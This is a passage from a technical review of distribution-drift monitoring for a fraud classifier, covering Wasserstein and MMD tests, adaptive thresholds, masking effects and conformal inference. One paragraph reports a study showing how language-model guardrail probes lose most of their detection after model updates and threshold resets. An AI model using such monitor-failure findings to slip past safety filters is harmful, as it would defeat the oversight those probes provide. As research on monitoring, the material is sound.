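(The paper's formulas also raise every mean by a full standard deviation in the last two rows. No test could have missed that, so the formulas are probably misprints.)

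Geometry explains why W1 found only the change in variance. Two random cases with 100 independent standardized features are typically √200, or about 14.1, apart. With only 100 cases in a batch, even the optimal transport plan has to move mass over distances of this order. Raising every mean by 0.04 increases the typical distance by only 0.006, while raising every variance by 5% increases it by 0.18. Changing the correlations leaves the average squared distance unchanged. A bank using joint W1 on 100 features could therefore miss a small rise in every mean that 100 separate tests would find.

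Tan and colleagues compared batched and unbatched tests with the same computing budget of about 100 million operations, which allowed 5,000 cases per window for the batched W1 test and only 76 for the unbatched permutation test. When variances rose by 5%, the batched test missed none of the changes and the unbatched test missed 40%. This supports batching when computing time is limited, but the unbatched test might have done better with equal windows. Even with its smaller windows, it did better on correlated features, missing 61% of changes at a correlation of 0.07 while the batched test missed 90%.

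Because each distance detects different changes, the team trained a small neural network on past comparisons with known outcomes to combine the p-values of four tests. It classified 71.4% of new comparisons correctly, compared with 57.5% for the best single test, Kullback-Leibler, and 35% for W1. These percentages are hard to interpret because 12 of the 13 test conditions contained drift, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 92%. The team had also trained the network on exactly the types and sizes of drift in the test.

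#### One feature drifts

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* injected drift into one feature, age, by raising it 5 to 20 years over ten days. With 200 cases a day, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on 30% of the drift days for the 5-year shift and on 90% for the 20-year shift. It took about 7 days to detect the small shift and 2 days to detect the large one. The stability index had similar rates, 40% and 84%, but raised more false alarms. Adversarial validation did not detect shifts smaller than 15 years.

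MMD detected no drift, even at 20 years. The listed preprocessing steps do not include scaling, and the census data have a column of sampling weights with values in the hundreds of thousands. If the detector measured distances between raw records, differences in that column would have hidden any difference in age. A joint or sliced W1 on the same unscaled records would probably have failed for the same reason.

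#### Failing Loudly and label drift

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton covered label drift in an older benchmark, *Failing Loudly* (2019). They altered images of digits and photographs of objects, and recorded how many images each two-sample test needed to detect the change. The Trendyol team repeated the experiment with three tests for *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* and got detection rates that differed from the original ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average.

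One of the changes removed images of some classes, which shifted the class frequencies. With 1,000 images, MMD detected this in 60% of comparisons on digits and 27% on photographs. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the pixels or on random combinations of them detected it in at most 27% on digits and 13% on photographs. Drift was also harder to detect when it affected a smaller share of cases. The pixel-by-pixel test typically needed 50 images to detect added noise when every image contained it, but 10,000 when only one in ten did. All fraud makes up only 2% of the bank's payments, so a new type of fraud will usually affect fewer than one payment in ten.

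### Concept drift with unchanged inputs

As shown earlier, a monitor that uses only the inputs cannot detect concept drift that leaves P(X) unchanged. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* tested monitoring with both inputs and labels on 20 artificial streams from the Harvard Dataverse, a public data archive. In each stream, the rule that links features to classes changes at three points, while the distribution of the features stays the same. The test compared the first half of each stream with the second.

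The experiments include a set of tests on single features, including W1 and the population stability index, and five tests on all columns together. Those five tests also use the true class as an extra column. The streams come from five generators.

| Test | Generators whose drift it detected |
|---|---|
| Single-feature tests | 1 of 5 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on each column, including the class | 3 of 5 |
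| Sliced Wasserstein, two versions of MMD, Kolmogorov-Smirnov on random projections | 5 of 5 |

The single-feature tests succeeded only once, and only because that generator also rescaled the class column when it changed the rule. The column-by-column Kolmogorov-Smirnov test succeeds when the rule change alters the class frequencies. It fails when only the relationship between the features and the class changes, for example when fraud moves from large purchases to small ones while its total share stays the same. The sliced distance can detect such a change because projecting onto a random direction mixes the class column with the features.

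This result depends on having the true labels. The researchers suggest adding the model's own prediction when it is available. This can help with other kinds of drift but, as explained earlier, not with this one. A bank could run the joint test only on payments whose labels had arrived, so the alarm would come weeks late.

The comparison also counted only detections, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score. The sliced test used the same fixed cut-off of 0.05 that failed on the unchanged images. A second experiment gives better evidence for MMD because it includes periods with no rule change. The researchers slid two windows of 5,000 cases along the streams. In three of the four generators they plotted, MMD's p-value fell below 0.05 around every rule change and stayed high in between. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on random projections succeeded only partly, in two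 generators.

### Injected drift in a production table

The largest experiment in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* uses a table with 137.5 million rows that supplies features to Trendyol's live recommendation system. Of its 158 ordinary numeric columns, 148 contain only zeros, including the columns for customer actions and shopping carts. The researchers kept the other ten and added an artificial label because the table has no outcome to predict.

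The original rule labels a product collection 1 if it has any visual similarity to the product it was built around, which is true of 22% of rows. The alternative rule uses text similarity instead and labels 45% of rows 1. The two rules disagree on 57% of rows. From 60% of the way through the stream, the researchers replaced some labels with those of the alternative rule. The change was sudden, gradual along one of two curves, or in recurring blocks, and the drift was strong or weak. By the researchers' settings, about 26% of labels change in a fully affected part of the stream under strong drift, and 1.4% under weak drift.

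They cut the stream into 50 buckets of about 2.75 million rows and compared each with a fixed reference window. Of the five tests, only the sliced Wasserstein distance and a fast version of MMD gave useful results. The fast version turns each row into 200 random wave-shaped features and compares their averages, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of rows. The table gives averages or ranges over the four schedules. The correlation is between the test statistic and the true amount of drift in each bucket.

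| Test | Drift | Correlation | Drifted buckets detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliced Wasserstein, fixed cut-off | Strong | 0.82 | 82.7% | about 10% |
| MMD, calibrated cut-off | Strong | 0.94 | 80.4% | 3.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein, fixed cut-off | Weak | about 0 | 10–17% | 8–10% |
| MMD, calibrated cut-off | Weak | −0.09 | 0% | about 3% |

The other three tests raised an alarm on at least 98% of the buckets without drift. For the column-by-column Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the researchers trace the problem to two columns of identifiers, one with 5.9 million distinct values. The reference sample and the bucket samples came from the first rows of different tables, so they contained different identifiers. This produced a gap of about 0.20 in every bucket, larger than the 0.06 gap that the injected drift produced in the label. Drawing both samples the same way, or dropping the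 identifiers, might prevent these alarms, but the researchers have not yet tested either remedy.

#### Why weak drift went undetected

Strong drift raises the share of positive labels from 22% to about 32%, which shifts the mean of one of the 11 columns by a quarter of a standard deviation. A random direction gives each column an average weight of about 0.25, so the sliced distance should be at least 0.06, just above the cut-off of 0.05. Weak drift changes 1.4% of the labels, and each change moves a value by 2.4 standard deviations, so it can add at most 0.014 × 2.4 × 0.25, or less than 0.01, to the sliced distance. More data would not have raised the distance above the cut-off.

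The noise floor for windows of this size is about 0.004. A lower cut-off might therefore have detected some of the weak drift, unless natural differences between buckets are just as large. The study didn't test any drift levels between its strong and weak settings, so it doesn't show how strong drift must be to be detected.

#### How much the calibration explains

The MMD cut-off came from the data and the Wasserstein cut-off didn't, so MMD's better results don't necessarily make it the better monitor. The researchers set the MMD cut-off at 0.003 by rounding up the 99th percentile of the MMD values from the 29 buckets before the drift in one scenario. They note that 29 values sharing one reference window cannot guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate, that one extreme bucket largely determines the percentile, and that the reported false-alarm rate includes the same buckets.

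The percentages are also based on small counts. The sliced test's higher detection rate comes from one extra detected bucket in each of two schedules. MMD raised one false alarm per schedule, and the sliced test raised two to five. The 95% intervals for 1 and 3 false alarms in 29 buckets are 0.6–17.2% and 3.6–26.4%, which overlap widely. The correlations, which do not depend on a cut-off, favor MMD, but their intervals overlap too. The researchers suggest calibrating the sliced distance in the same way but did not try it.

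Some of the alarms counted as false reflected real differences in the production data. The Wasserstein cut-off was about 12 times the noise floor, so sampling noise cannot explain alarms in a tenth of the buckets. In every scenario, the MMD value of bucket 25 was about 20 times the average before the drift. Its collections were 19% larger on average than those in the reference data, and its similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower, while the neighboring buckets differed by less than 2%. The researchers had injected nothing into bucket 25, so alarms there were counted as errors.

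### Alarm thresholds that change over time

The experiments above hold the alarm threshold fixed and count detection errors. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, argue that the best threshold changes over time and that operators should judge a threshold by the classifier's accuracy. In one of their examples, a new pattern appears for a single case before the old one returns. A perfect detector raises two alarms and triggers retraining twice, while a less sensitive one ignores the brief change and ends up with a more accurate classifier.

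Their algorithm processes the stream in chunks and tests every alarm. When the drift statistic passes the threshold, three copies of the classifier run side by side for a few chunks:

| Copy | Assumption | If this copy is the most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the previous chunk | The alarm came late | Lower the threshold to the previous chunk's statistic |
| Adapted to the current chunk | The alarm came on time | Keep the threshold |
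| Not adapted | The alarm was false | Raise the threshold just above the current statistic |

The most accurate copy then becomes the new classifier.

The researchers added this procedure to existing detectors and tested it with three kinds of classifier on flight delays, electricity prices, power supply, images and several artificial streams. Accuracy improved in most combinations, often by one or two percentage points. The largest gains came with a neural network, whose accuracy rose from 78% to 94% on one artificial stream. With a simple classifier on the flight data, the procedure reduced one detector's alarms from 36 to 3 over 58 chunks, and accuracy rose from 49% to 58%.

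Accuracy fell in some combinations. With another detector on the flight data, it dropped from 55.6% to 52.2% when the classifier retrained only after alarms. The researchers attribute such cases to a copy that happened to do well during the short comparison. Against other recent methods, the best version of the procedure had the highest accuracy on five of eight datasets, although the paper says at one point that it did so on all eight.

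Fewer alarms helped partly because the simple classifier discarded what it had learned after every alarm and retrained on a single chunk of 1,000 cases. Having fewer alarms would help less if the operators responded more cautiously, for example by checking the labels before retraining.

The paper also proves that the best changing threshold is at least as good as the best fixed one, which is true by definition because a fixed threshold is a special case of a changing one. To show that a changing threshold can be strictly better, Lu and colleagues pick the best threshold for each stretch of the stream in hindsight and add up the results as if the thresholds in one stretch had no effect on the classifier in the next. They do not prove that their algorithm finds these thresholds.

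The larger obstacle for the bank is that the procedure needs labels to measure accuracy on each chunk as it arrives, but fraud labels take days or weeks. None of the detectors paired with the procedure uses W1. If the threshold moves after every alarm, the false-alarm guarantees described earlier also no longer apply, and new ones would have to be proved for the combined procedure.

### What injected drift leaves out

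Injected drift has a known date and size, so an experiment can measure how sensitive a monitor is to it with the data and windows tested. The result may not hold for natural drift. In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tested drift detectors on artificial streams and on two real ones in which earlier work had dated a change. On artificial streams with balanced classes and abrupt drift, ADWIN, which monitors the classifier's errors, detected every change immediately and raised no false alarms. On real flight data, where the change came with the weekend, it raised false alarms on both of the preceding days with four of five classifiers. Nearly all the other detectors also raised alarms on both days.

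Two days are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the researchers doubted that the artificial streams behave like real ones when classes are unbalanced. They doubted this because detectors that monitor the inputs missed many changes on the artificial streams once one class was twice as common as the other, yet one of these detectors found the change in real electricity prices exactly, with no false alarm, at a ratio of about six to one. The bank's data are more unbalanced still, with 49 genuine payments for every fraud.

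The Trendyol experiment used real features, but the researchers ordered the rows by a hash of their identifiers, a scrambled code unrelated to dates. The experiment therefore could not reproduce the weekday and seasonal patterns of a production stream, or the false alarms those patterns cause.

Drift is also far more common in these experiments than it may be in practice. Under most of Trendyol's schedules, 21 of 50 buckets contained drift. If only one bucket in 100 did, a test with a detection rate of 80.4% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2% would produce only about one genuine alarm in five. The sliced test, with rates of 82.7% and 10%, would produce about one in 13.

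Finally, the Trendyol, batching and *Cry Wolf* experiments tested whether a distribution had changed, without running a classifier whose decisions could get worse. In the Trendyol test, a missed weak drift might have been harmless, or it might have been concentrated in the few cases that matter most. A bank therefore cannot use these detection rates to decide whether to move its decision threshold after an alarm.

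## How automatic adaptation hides degradation

Many systems adapt without anyone first investigating an alarm. The software may move the decision threshold every night, replace last month's reference window with this month's, or update the classifier after each labelled case. These adjustments can keep a monitored number steady while the classifier's real performance falls, an effect called masking.

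### Holding the flag rate constant

Suppose the bank's investigators have time for about 2,580 alerts per 100,000 payments. An engineer might program a controller that always flags the 2.58% of payments with the highest scores. If fraud rises from 2% to 5%, every 100,000 payments include 5,000 frauds, but the controller still flags only 2,580 payments. Recall cannot exceed 2,580/5,000, or about 52%, even if every flagged payment is a fraud.

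By the odds correction, the cost-optimal threshold falls from 0.10 to 0.041. The controller instead raises the threshold to keep the flag rate constant, because more payments now have high scores. With the bell-shaped score distributions assumed earlier, the controller's threshold ends at about 0.95.

| Per 100,000 payments, 5% fraud | Threshold left at 0.10 | Threshold lowered to 0.041 | Controller |
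|---|---|---|---|
| Payments flagged | 4,950 | about 6,600 | 2,580 |
| Recall | 80% | 85% | 52% |
| Precision | 81% | 64% | over 99% |
| Cost in units | 9,950 | about 9,180 | about 21,800 |

The controller costs more than twice as much as doing nothing, yet the dashboard looks healthy. The flag rate is still 2.58%, W1 on the flags is zero, and the fraud rate inferred from the flag rate is still 2%. Precision has risen from 62% to over 99%, so investigators, who see only flagged payments, might conclude the classifier has improved.

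In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in filters that flag harmful requests to a language model. The filters read the model's internal activations, so their scores can shift whenever developers update the model. Resetting the threshold to flag the same share of all traffic as before the update worked when 1% of requests were harmful before and after. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, the filters caught only 21% to 23% of harmful requests across seven pairs of models, and when it rose to 25%, they caught 4% to 5%. Shire and Kim also reset the threshold using stored harmless requests, which brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target without new labels. The filters then caught 35% to 72% of harmful requests, depending on the model and dataset.

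*Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026), which screens blockchain addresses for financial crime, calls the quantity that such a threshold fixes the "population alert rate". This rate is a screening budget and doesn't measure how many of the flagged addresses are innocent. A threshold can also miss the budget. On one blockchain, a threshold meant to flag about 13,000 addresses flagged 281 because many addresses had the same score.

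Operators still have good reasons to limit alerts. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) describes a network-security system with about 2,500 detectors, where a slightly misplaced threshold could produce tens of thousands of alerts an hour. Analysts cannot read that many, and downstream automated systems can fail under the load. In *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of Brazil's instant-payment system, a flagged payment waits for review for at most 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, then goes through even if nobody has reviewed it. With one fixed rule, 52% of alerts expired without review. Matching the analysts' shifts to the daily pattern of arrivals cut this to 2% with the same total hours.

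A bank with a fixed team may therefore have to limit how many alerts it reviews. It can still count the payments that score above the cost-optimal threshold and report how many went unreviewed.

Bridges and colleagues limit alerts without adjusting the threshold in response to the alert count. Each detector has a probability model of normal traffic and raises an alert when an event is among the least likely fraction β under that model. If the traffic follows the model, the expected number of alerts is at most β times the number of events. An excess of alerts is therefore a useful warning that the model no longer fits. A controller that adjusts the threshold to keep the alert count on target removes this warning.

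Another option is to hold the false-positive rate constant. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) recommends this for security software, where malicious cases change quickly and benign ones change slowly. It calibrates each new model release separately on benign scores, so that a given threshold on the calibrated score always flags the same share of benign cases. At the bank, this would leave the threshold at 0.10 after the rise in fraud, and the flag rate would climb visibly to 4.95%.

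A constant false-positive rate can hide a loss of recall. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector of attacks on industrial equipment whose false-positive rate rose as sensors aged and operating conditions changed. Recalibration and retraining held the rate down, but the models detected only two of six attacks. Six attacks are too few to measure recall precisely. The rising false-positive rate was the sign of ageing, and recalibration removed that sign whether or not the detector could still find attacks.

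### A reference window that follows the data

A monitor with a rolling reference window compares today's payments with yesterday's. Suppose the mean of one feature rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day and the alarm threshold is 0.05. With 100,000 payments a day, the noise floor is about 0.006, so the daily distance stays near 0.01 and never reaches the threshold. After 100 days, the mean has risen by one standard deviation. A monitor that compared each day with the first day would have raised an alarm within about a week.

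A permutation test does not solve the problem on smaller streams. With 10,000 payments a day, a shift of 0.01 is smaller than the random difference between two days' means. A 5% test would raise an alarm on about one day in nine, compared with one in 20 without drift, and the team would probably attribute most of these alarms to chance.

Medical statisticians call a similar accumulation "bio-creep". If each new version of a model only has to be about as good as the previous one, a series of slightly worse versions can all be approved. In the simulations of *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), this happened regularly under policies that did not control the error rate over the whole series. Two policies that did control it limited bio-creep and still approved beneficial changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning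 algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that such control assumes all the data come from a single distribution, so it can fail under drift.

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) identifies the changes that each kind of reference window can never reveal, even with unlimited data and an alarm threshold of zero.

| Reference window | Changes that escape it |
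|---|---|
| The window just before the current one | Cycles that repeat once per window length |
| A fixed early window | The same cycles, if they start after the reference period and have the same average as it |
| A growing window of all past data | Changes within the initial period, if the later data stay constant at its average |

A slow trend does not appear in the table. Even a rolling comparison would detect it with unlimited data, so the monitor in the example misses it only because its alarm threshold must be above zero.

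The detector's insensitivity to cycles can be useful. Demand in a water network changes between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. When Hinder and colleagues compared adjacent one-day windows, the detector flagged weekends, but with one-week windows it mainly flagged a leak. Similarly, a bank can ignore the weekly cycle of payments by comparing whole weeks.

### Monitoring flags behind a movable threshold

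The flag rate depends on both the payments and the threshold, so when the threshold changes automatically, a monitor of the flags no longer measures the same thing.

Suppose the bank lowers its threshold to 0.041 during a wave of fraud, and fraud then returns to 2%. At this threshold, recall is 85% and the false-positive rate is 2.5%, so the system flags 4.15% of payments. In the reference window, recorded at a threshold of 0.10, it flagged 2.58%. W1 between the two windows' flags is 0.016, almost nine times the noise floor for two windows of 10,000 payments. The monitor raises an alarm although the distribution of payments is the same as in the reference window.

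The monitor can also miss a real increase in fraud, because the constant-rate controller cancels its effect on the flag rate. This can happen even if the controller takes an hour to respond. A jump of 2.37 percentage points in the flag rate then lasts for one hour in 24 and raises the daily average by only about 0.1 points, which is below the noise floor for windows of 10,000 payments.

Updating the reference window after each threshold change removes the unnecessary alarms, but it also turns the window into a rolling reference. If the bank resets it during the wave of fraud, the higher fraud rate becomes the baseline for later comparisons.

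### Adaptive conformal inference

Some systems output a set of possible answers instead of a single one. A conformal predictor builds these sets so that they contain the true answer in a chosen share of cases, say 90%, which is called the coverage. The guarantee requires past and new cases to be exchangeable, so it fails under drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, restore the coverage with feedback. Let α be the target error rate, here 0.10, and α_t the rate the system aims for at step t. Once the true answer is known, err_t is 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise, and

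α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

After a miss, α_t falls and the next set tends to be larger, while a hit raises α_t slightly and tends to make the next set smaller. The step size γ determines how quickly the system reacts, but a large γ makes the sets swing between too small and too large.

The long-run guarantee follows from the update rule alone. When α_t falls below zero, the system outputs every possible answer, so it cannot miss and α_t must rise again. When α_t exceeds one, the set is empty, so the system must miss and α_t falls. It therefore never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates gives

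|average error rate over T cases − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With α₁ = 0.10 and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 10,000 cases, the error rate is within 1.81 percentage points of 10%, however the data changed. In their test on stock-market volatility, a predictor without feedback failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis, while the adaptive one kept its coverage close to the target.

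This argument holds even if the classifier is bad. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024) point out in *Beyond Conformal Predictors* that even random prediction sets satisfy the bound, as long as the system outputs the full label set when α_t reaches zero and the empty set when it reaches one. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives an even simpler example, a system that ignores the data and outputs the largest possible set 90% of the time and the smallest possible set 10% of the time.

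As a classifier deteriorates, the feedback keeps coverage steady by enlarging the sets. Suppose there are two equally common classes and the classifier becomes no better than chance. A set with one label is then right half the time, so 90% coverage requires 80% of the sets to contain both labels. A dashboard showing only coverage would still read 90%. Coverage is also as uninformative as accuracy about rare classes, because if 2% of payments are fraudulent, labelling every payment genuine gives 98% coverage.

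*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) shows that coverage can hide large differences in interval width. In one simulation, five models with this kind of feedback had coverage between 90.5% and 95.8%, against a target of 90%, but their average prediction interval widths ranged from 2.9 to 6.3 units. A team should therefore plot set size next to coverage.

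When nothing adjusts the prediction sets automatically, a drop in coverage can warn operators that a model is degrading. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models of chronic kidney disease with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage fell from 97% to 22% on data from a different patient population. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of these patients, and that answer was wrong for about three quarters of them. Adaptive conformal inference would have enlarged the prediction sets until coverage recovered, and the operators would have lost the warning.

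The feedback also has a downside when nothing has changed. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, rewrite the method as a score threshold that rises after a miss and falls after a hit. With a constant step size, the threshold moves after every case, even on stable data. A perfect predictor with a 10% error rate makes about 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases, give or take 30 by chance. A rule that allows much less variation than this has to correct for random variation. Gui and colleagues prove that a long-run guarantee causes essentially no loss of performance on stable data if the permitted deviation in the error rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T, and that stricter guarantees always cause some loss. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes the related point that a hard limit on cumulative misses can require larger sets.

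### The blind spot paradox

Updating the classifier itself can also hide drift. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when one component repairs the classifier while another monitors its errors for drift.

The main classifier was an adaptive random forest, an ensemble of ten decision trees that vote. Each tree learns from every new labelled case and has its own ADWIN detector. When that detector finds a change, the forest replaces the tree with a newly trained one. A monitor outside the forest tracks whether each prediction is right or wrong and is supposed to alert the operators. In most experiments, this was a cumulative monitor, such as CUSUM or the closely related Page-Hinkley test, which adds up excess errors until the total reaches an alarm threshold λ.

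In the simplest experiment, each case had two random features, and its class depended on whether their sum exceeded a limit. At a known moment, the researchers moved the limit, which immediately raised the error rate by Δe. In the most severe case, Δe was about 0.50, so a nearly perfect classifier became no better than chance. The forest recovered so quickly that an ordinary sliding-window average of the error rate rose by only about 0.02.

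#### The starvation bound

Let W be the number of cases the forest needs to recover, and let s₀ be the evidence the monitor has already accumulated when the change happens. Let μ be Δe minus a small tolerance that the monitor ignores. While the forest is recovering, the monitor gains μ per case on average, or μW in total. After that, the evidence drains away. Minato and colleagues prove that if λ is greater than s₀ + μW,

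P(the evidence reaches λ before recovery) ≤ W · exp(−(2/W)(λ − s₀ − μW)²).

The monitor will almost certainly miss the change if its alarm threshold is well above the average evidence plus a margin for random variation, which grows roughly as √W. Suppose the error rate jumps by 0.33, the tolerance is 0.01, and the forest recovers in 50 cases. The monitor collects about 16 units of evidence, but reaching an alarm threshold of 50 would take about 156 cases at the higher error rate. By the bound, a monitor with any threshold above about 29 misses this change at least 95% of the time.

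To find out what erases the evidence, the researchers replayed the same streams with parts of the forest switched off. Ordinary learning in the existing trees removed 98.6% of the excess errors, the first replacement of a tree removed 0.71%, and later replacements removed 0.56%. These shares depend on the order in which the researchers switched the parts back on. Although the first replacement removed few errors, it made changes harder to detect. With Δe at 0.33 and λ at 50, the monitor detected 49 of 100 changes when the forest could not replace trees, 18 when it could replace one, and none when it ran normally.

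#### Larger changes are harder to detect

At λ = 25, the monitor missed every change with Δe below 0.11, because the signal was weak. It missed 8% of changes near 0.33, but 96% at 0.50. A larger change produces more errors per case, but it also makes the forest adapt faster. The average peak of the evidence rose from about 5 for the smallest changes to about 33 for Δe between 0.19 and 0.25, then fell to 19 at 0.50. Older benchmarks did not show the effect, partly because their changes were too small. In SEA, a common artificial benchmark, Δe never exceeds 0.21.

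With a lower alarm threshold of λ = 8, the monitor reliably detected changes above 0.15 but raised too many false alarms once the stream contained ordinary errors. A threshold of about 22 worked for changes between 0.20 and 0.40. For changes below 0.12, no threshold both detected the change and kept false alarms within the limit.

The next experiment used simulated financial series with 1,080 changes in market conditions. The table shows how many each combination detected. The static forest also has many trees, but it has no detectors that replace them.

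| Monitor | Single plain tree | Adaptive forest | Static forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page-Hinkley | 932 | 0 | 913 |
| EDDM, which tracks the gaps between errors | 882 | 0 | not reported |
| ADWIN | not reported | 1,063 | 959 |

On noisier data, the same pairing raised too many alarms. In a stream of insect-sensor recordings with one real transition, the Page-Hinkley test raised 86 alarms with the adaptive forest and 7 with the plain tree. According to the researchers, the forest sometimes replaces a tree unnecessarily, and the new tree, which has trained on little data, makes a burst of errors that the test flags as drift.

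#### The case for adapting anyway

ADWIN did well in the financial simulation because it compares the average error in two windows and does not need to accumulate evidence up to a fixed total. Its F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1, was at least 0.96 with the adaptive forest. ADWIN detected more changes with the adaptive forest than with the static one. But the financial streams had no errors before the change, which made the task easier. ADWIN's F1 was only 0.06 on the insect stream with the 86 alarms.

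Freezing the model lets a cumulative monitor detect drift, but the model's errors then affect customers. After the most severe shift, the static forest's accuracy was about 74.5%, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive forest. A missed alarm may do little harm if the classifier has really recovered, but the bank would still want to know that thieves had changed their methods, because it might need to warn customers or block the stolen cards.

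The study includes a bank-account fraud benchmark, but its drift barely changed the error rate, so the benchmark could not show the blind spot. The researchers also assumed that each label arrives before the next prediction, which is not true of fraud labels.

#### What follows for thresholds and Wasserstein monitors

Minato and colleagues studied self-updating classifiers and monitors that track the classifiers' errors. They did not test moving decision thresholds or Wasserstein monitors, so the rest of this subsection is inference.

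W1 on the raw features should avoid the paradox, because updating the classifier does not change the payments. Minato and colleagues list such input monitors as future work. W1 on the scores or flags of an adapting system is more vulnerable to the paradox. If the system adapts faster than the current window fills with new data, most of the window looks normal, as with the hourly controller. The starvation bound does not apply, because W1 compares windows and does not accumulate errors. The risk depends instead on how long the disturbance lasts relative to the window.

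### Keeping the degradation visible

The bank can keep a fixed reference window beside the rolling one. The rolling window helps date a sudden change, and the fixed window measures how far the data have moved in total. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* reports that the fixed window also takes less computation. Hinder and colleagues prove that a change has to escape both comparisons to go undetected. A cycle that matches the window length can still escape both, and comparing windows of different lengths would help. After a lasting but harmless change, such as the arrival of many student customers, the fixed monitor will raise an alarm every day. Somebody then has to decide to replace the reference, and should save the old one.

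The bank should also monitor scores before it applies the threshold. When fraud rises from 2% to 5% under the constant-rate controller, W1 on the flags is zero, but W1 on the scores is about 0.020 under the same bell-shaped assumptions. That is more than ten times the noise floor for windows of 10,000 payments. A simpler check is to count the payments that score above 0.10, as for the fraud-rate estimate. Both checks work only while the classifier stays the same, because retraining can change the scores of the same payments.

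#### A frozen comparison model

A frozen comparison model is an unadapted copy of the classifier and its threshold that scores the same stream without acting on it. If nothing has adapted, the two systems make identical decisions. In the constant-rate example, the frozen copy flags 4,950 payments per 100,000 and the live system flags 2,580. This gap appears on the first day, without labels, and it cannot come from sampling differences because both systems score the same payments. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) formalizes this idea by tracking how well a model does relative to a reference model, because a single number is hard to interpret alone.

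A frozen copy of the forest might also help with the blind spot. The adaptive forest could make the decisions while the monitor tracks the errors of the frozen copy, whose mistakes persist. This arrangement is another inference, because Minato and colleagues tested the static forest only as a replacement for the adaptive one. They propose a different design, also untested, in which the external monitor controls when the forest may learn.

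A frozen copy becomes less accurate with time, so a growing gap between it and the live system can mean that the live system is adapting well. Deciding which system is right requires labels, and the bank may never get one for a payment that the live system blocked. Without labels, comparing the two also cannot reveal the thieves' small grocery purchases, because both systems give them the same low scores.

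#### Limits on threshold movement

The bank can log every automatic threshold change and limit the total movement since a person last approved the threshold. Limiting only the size of each step is not enough because small changes can accumulate, as they do with a rolling reference. If each step raises the threshold by 5% of its current value, 30 steps raise it from 0.10 to 0.43.

Suppose the bank requires approval before the threshold leaves the range from 0.05 to 0.20. When fraud rises to 5%, the constant-rate controller stops at 0.20 instead of 0.95. Recall is then about 76%, and the flag rate rises to about 4.2%, which the team will notice. The limit also delays the correct move to 0.041 until somebody approves it, but leaving the threshold at 0.10 costs only about 8% more than the optimum.

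Some researchers build such a limit into the monitor. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild shifts and raises an alarm on severe ones. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) studied models that keep adjusting to unlabelled data after deployment. They call this a temporary solution because a model may eventually deteriorate so far that its operators have to take it offline and retrain it. Their monitor estimates the adapting model's error without new labels and raises an alarm when performance falls below a set standard.

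#### Small labelled audits

Random audits measure missed fraud directly, while the other methods give only indirect evidence of it. Under the constant-rate controller, about 2.5% of unflagged payments are frauds, up from 0.4%. The audit of 500 unflagged payments described earlier would find about 12 frauds on average instead of two, and its warning rule would detect the change about 98% of the time. The bank has to choose the payments at random from all those it did not flag, because a sample taken only from just below the controller's threshold would change every time the threshold moved.

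## Experiments on what to do after an alarm

After an alarm, the bank can leave the system alone, move the decision threshold, recalibrate the scores, retrain the classifier or ask a person to investigate. Five experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested such responses. None used a Wasserstein distance as the trigger, so they measure how well each response works but not how well W1 would trigger it.

### Recalibrating or retraining a loan model

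In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) tested a rule called Drift-Triggered Reliability Control on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018, a fifth of which defaulted. They trained a classifier on the loans from before 2010, then scored each later year's loans in turn.

The drift signal compares a year's loans with those of roughly the previous three years. It averages the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic over five numeric features and the Jensen-Shannon divergence over five categorical ones, then takes the mean of the two results. The rule combines this signal with the classifier's AUC and calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates.

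| Drift signal | Calibration and AUC | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | None |
| Moderate | Calibration acceptable | None |
| Moderate | Calibration poor | Recalibrate |
| Severe | Both acceptable | Retrain |
| Severe | Either one poor | Retrain and recalibrate |

Rahman and Tabassum charged five units for each retraining and one for each recalibration. They also measured volatility, the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error.

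| Policy, 2010–2018 | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never change the model | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
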